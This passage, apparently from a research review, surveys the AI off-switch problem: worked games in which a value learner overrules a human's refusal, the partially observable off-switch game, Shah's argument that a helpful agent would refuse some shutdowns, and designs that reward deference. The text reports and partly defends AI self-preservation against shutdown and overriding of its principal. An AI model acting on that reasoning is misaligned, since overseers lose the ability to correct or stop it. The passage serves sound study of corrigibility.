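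Neth adds that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and that an advanced AI would probably realise its own updating might fail. Any chance of failure means there is some situation in which the AI should refuse free information. This doesn't show that such situations are common, but Neth sees no good reason to assume they are rare.

His other reason is that the AI might doubt what people tell it. In the hotel example, Rob values the hotel between −10 and 90, booking it outright is worth 40, and proposing it to Alice is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving him or herself, proposing is worth 40.5 − 41ε. That is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2 percent.

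If ε is 2 percent, Rob may still ask. If Alice says no, Rob estimates an 84 percent chance that she would dislike the hotel. But a hotel she would like is worth 45 points on average, and one she would dislike is worth −5. Booking it anyway has an expected value of about 2.8, so Rob overrules her.

Changing values make this worse for a learner that aims at later values. Suppose Alice answers honestly today, but there is a 5 percent chance that her view of the hotel will have reversed by the time she stays there. Her answer then has a 5 percent chance of being wrong about the later view, which is what Rob wants to know. Deferring is worth about 38.5, and Rob should book without her approval. So drift can give Rob a reason to ask again later and also a reason to disregard what she says now.

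Whether this is good for Alice depends on Rob's prior. If she would in fact love most such hotels, as Rob expects, he is right to discount an occasional refusal. But the off-switch result was attractive because designers would not have to get the prior right. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. An AI that is confident in the plan and slightly doubts people's answers would go ahead without asking.

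### When the learner knows things that the person does not

A perfectly rational person who always answers correctly may still not get the final say. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), study an AI and a human who want the same result but have different information. In their File Deletion Game, the human wants help deleting files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI writes code that is equally likely to be legacy (for version 1.0) or modern (for version 2.0), and only the AI knows which. The table shows the value of running the code in each case. Not running it is worth zero.

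| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for her decision, her best policy is to refuse if she has version 1.0 and approve if she has version 2.0, because she cannot tell which code it has written. This averages 1 point. In the best pair of strategies, the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, while she decides as before. This averages 7/4 points. The AI sometimes runs code that she would have stopped had she known everything, but the loss is small.

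Garber and colleagues also prove that if the AI's observations tell it nothing beyond what the human's tell her, the AI always defers in some optimal pair of strategies. If her observations add nothing to the AI's, it never defers in some optimal pair. So the AI's uncertainty about the human isn't enough to keep her in charge. She must also know something the AI doesn't, and the AI must have no better way to find out.

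This makes asking a possible substitute for deferring. Always deferring is optimal if the AI can tell Alice everything it has observed, but the AI never needs to defer if she can tell it everything she has observed. In the File Deletion Game, either kind of full communication would give an average of 2 points, so the payoff alone does not determine who should be in charge. A value learner that became excellent at asking Alice about her changing values would move towards the case where it can decide everything itself.

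Giving the human more information does not reliably make the AI defer more either. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the AI's best strategy is to run one of its two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

Garber and colleagues argue that a refusal to defer can matter even when it raises people's payoffs in the game, because those payoffs may not represent all of people's preferences. Payoff functions cannot express some of the more complex ones. Garber and colleagues leave open how often cases like theirs occur in practice. Their game also has only one round, and it assumes that asking does not itself lower the payoffs.

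### Whether a helpful agent should refuse some shutdowns

Shah thinks a truly helpful agent would refuse some shutdowns, and that this is fine. If a toddler in a tantrum wishes its parents were dead, he says, parents devoted to the child would not kill themselves. He also expects a correctly specified learner to learn for a long time before settling on what people value. An AI with a billion years ahead of it should spend a thousand of them on one more fact about human values if there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that the fact would double what it achieves.

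This is a good answer to anyone who thinks obedience is always best for people, since parents who obeyed a toddler's every order would harm it. But other adults can check whether parents are acting well, and most people can agree on who is a toddler. Rob is the learner under dispute, yet it makes that judgement itself, and it might see an adult with an unusual reason for switching it off as a child in a tantrum.

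Shah accepts that nobody knows how to specify such a learner correctly, and agrees that it would have less room for error without a working off switch. His position therefore depends on the learner's model being right.

Christiano attributes to Russell the hope that cognitive science will keep pace with AI. This hope is more modest because it doesn't require a final account of human values. Christiano finds it mostly plausible as a stopgap for a short period, or if AI does much of the cognitive science. This approach suits changing values well, because no account of them would be final.

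But Rob can keep pace with changing human values only if people can revise it, and it will judge any new account of those values by its current one. It may accept an improvement that it understands as new evidence about Alice but resist one that changes what it counts as evidence. Russell's approach therefore seems to need a separate reason for an AI to accept correction, at least until each new account is in place.

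### Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

That reason could be a preference about requests themselves. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives the example of a dog that would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when its owner asks. The dog has no doubt that the food is tasty, but its preference depends on whether its owner has asked. An AI could likewise prefer to keep working when nobody has asked it to stop, but prefer stopping to ignoring a request to stop.

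*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes an AI that learns people's preferences and uses its uncertainty to decide when to consult them about ordinary tasks, but always puts an instruction to shut down ahead of any task. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI chooses between acting and asking, and its reason to permit oversight comes from the rewards it has learned, not from doubt about what the human wants.

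Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the most detailed proposal of this kind. The AI maximises a weighted sum of five scores, which reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible changes, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that the task cannot outweigh the others. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the best policy always waits, whatever each side knows, so the AI would wait even if it were certain what Alice wants. The result also holds if Alice makes mistakes.

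In the File Deletion Game, always waiting is worth 1 point instead of 7/4. An AI that truthfully told the human which code it had written could raise this to 2, so the loss comes from poor communication and not from deference alone. In the oak example, Rob would warn Alice that she might regret the patio and then let her choose it.

Waiting for approval doesn't guarantee good results, because Alice may approve of something harmful. Nayebi proves that an AI can satisfy the requirements for accepting correction and still leave people worse off on average, and that it can benefit them while violating those requirements. His guarantee of benefit assumes that the overseer stops the AI whenever she expects its action to be worse than doing nothing.

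The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. It requires the gaps between the weights to be larger than anything the AI could gain later, but the possible gains grow with the weights too. The conditions can therefore hold only if the AI values each round's reward at less than a ninth of the previous round's, which rules out an assistant that cares about next year. A likely reason for this limit is that an AI rewarded every time it waits would lose those rewards when someone switched it off.

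Other researchers have tried to make an AI indifferent to how long it runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes agents in small grid worlds that learned, almost perfectly, to collect as many coins as possible for any given length of game without preferring longer games. But when pressing a button would extend the game and let them collect more coins, they pressed it only about half the time, however many extra coins they could get. The paper argues that this could be too large a loss of performance.

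Designs that reward deference directly do not need Alice's values to keep changing, and they still work if Rob learns everything about her. They defer to whatever she wants at the time, so they serve her present self over her past or future selves. This does not stop Rob from influencing what she wants. Nayebi's scores for truthfulness and low impact would rule out some manipulation, but Rob could still change Alice's mind by choosing which true things to tell her, and then wait for her approval.
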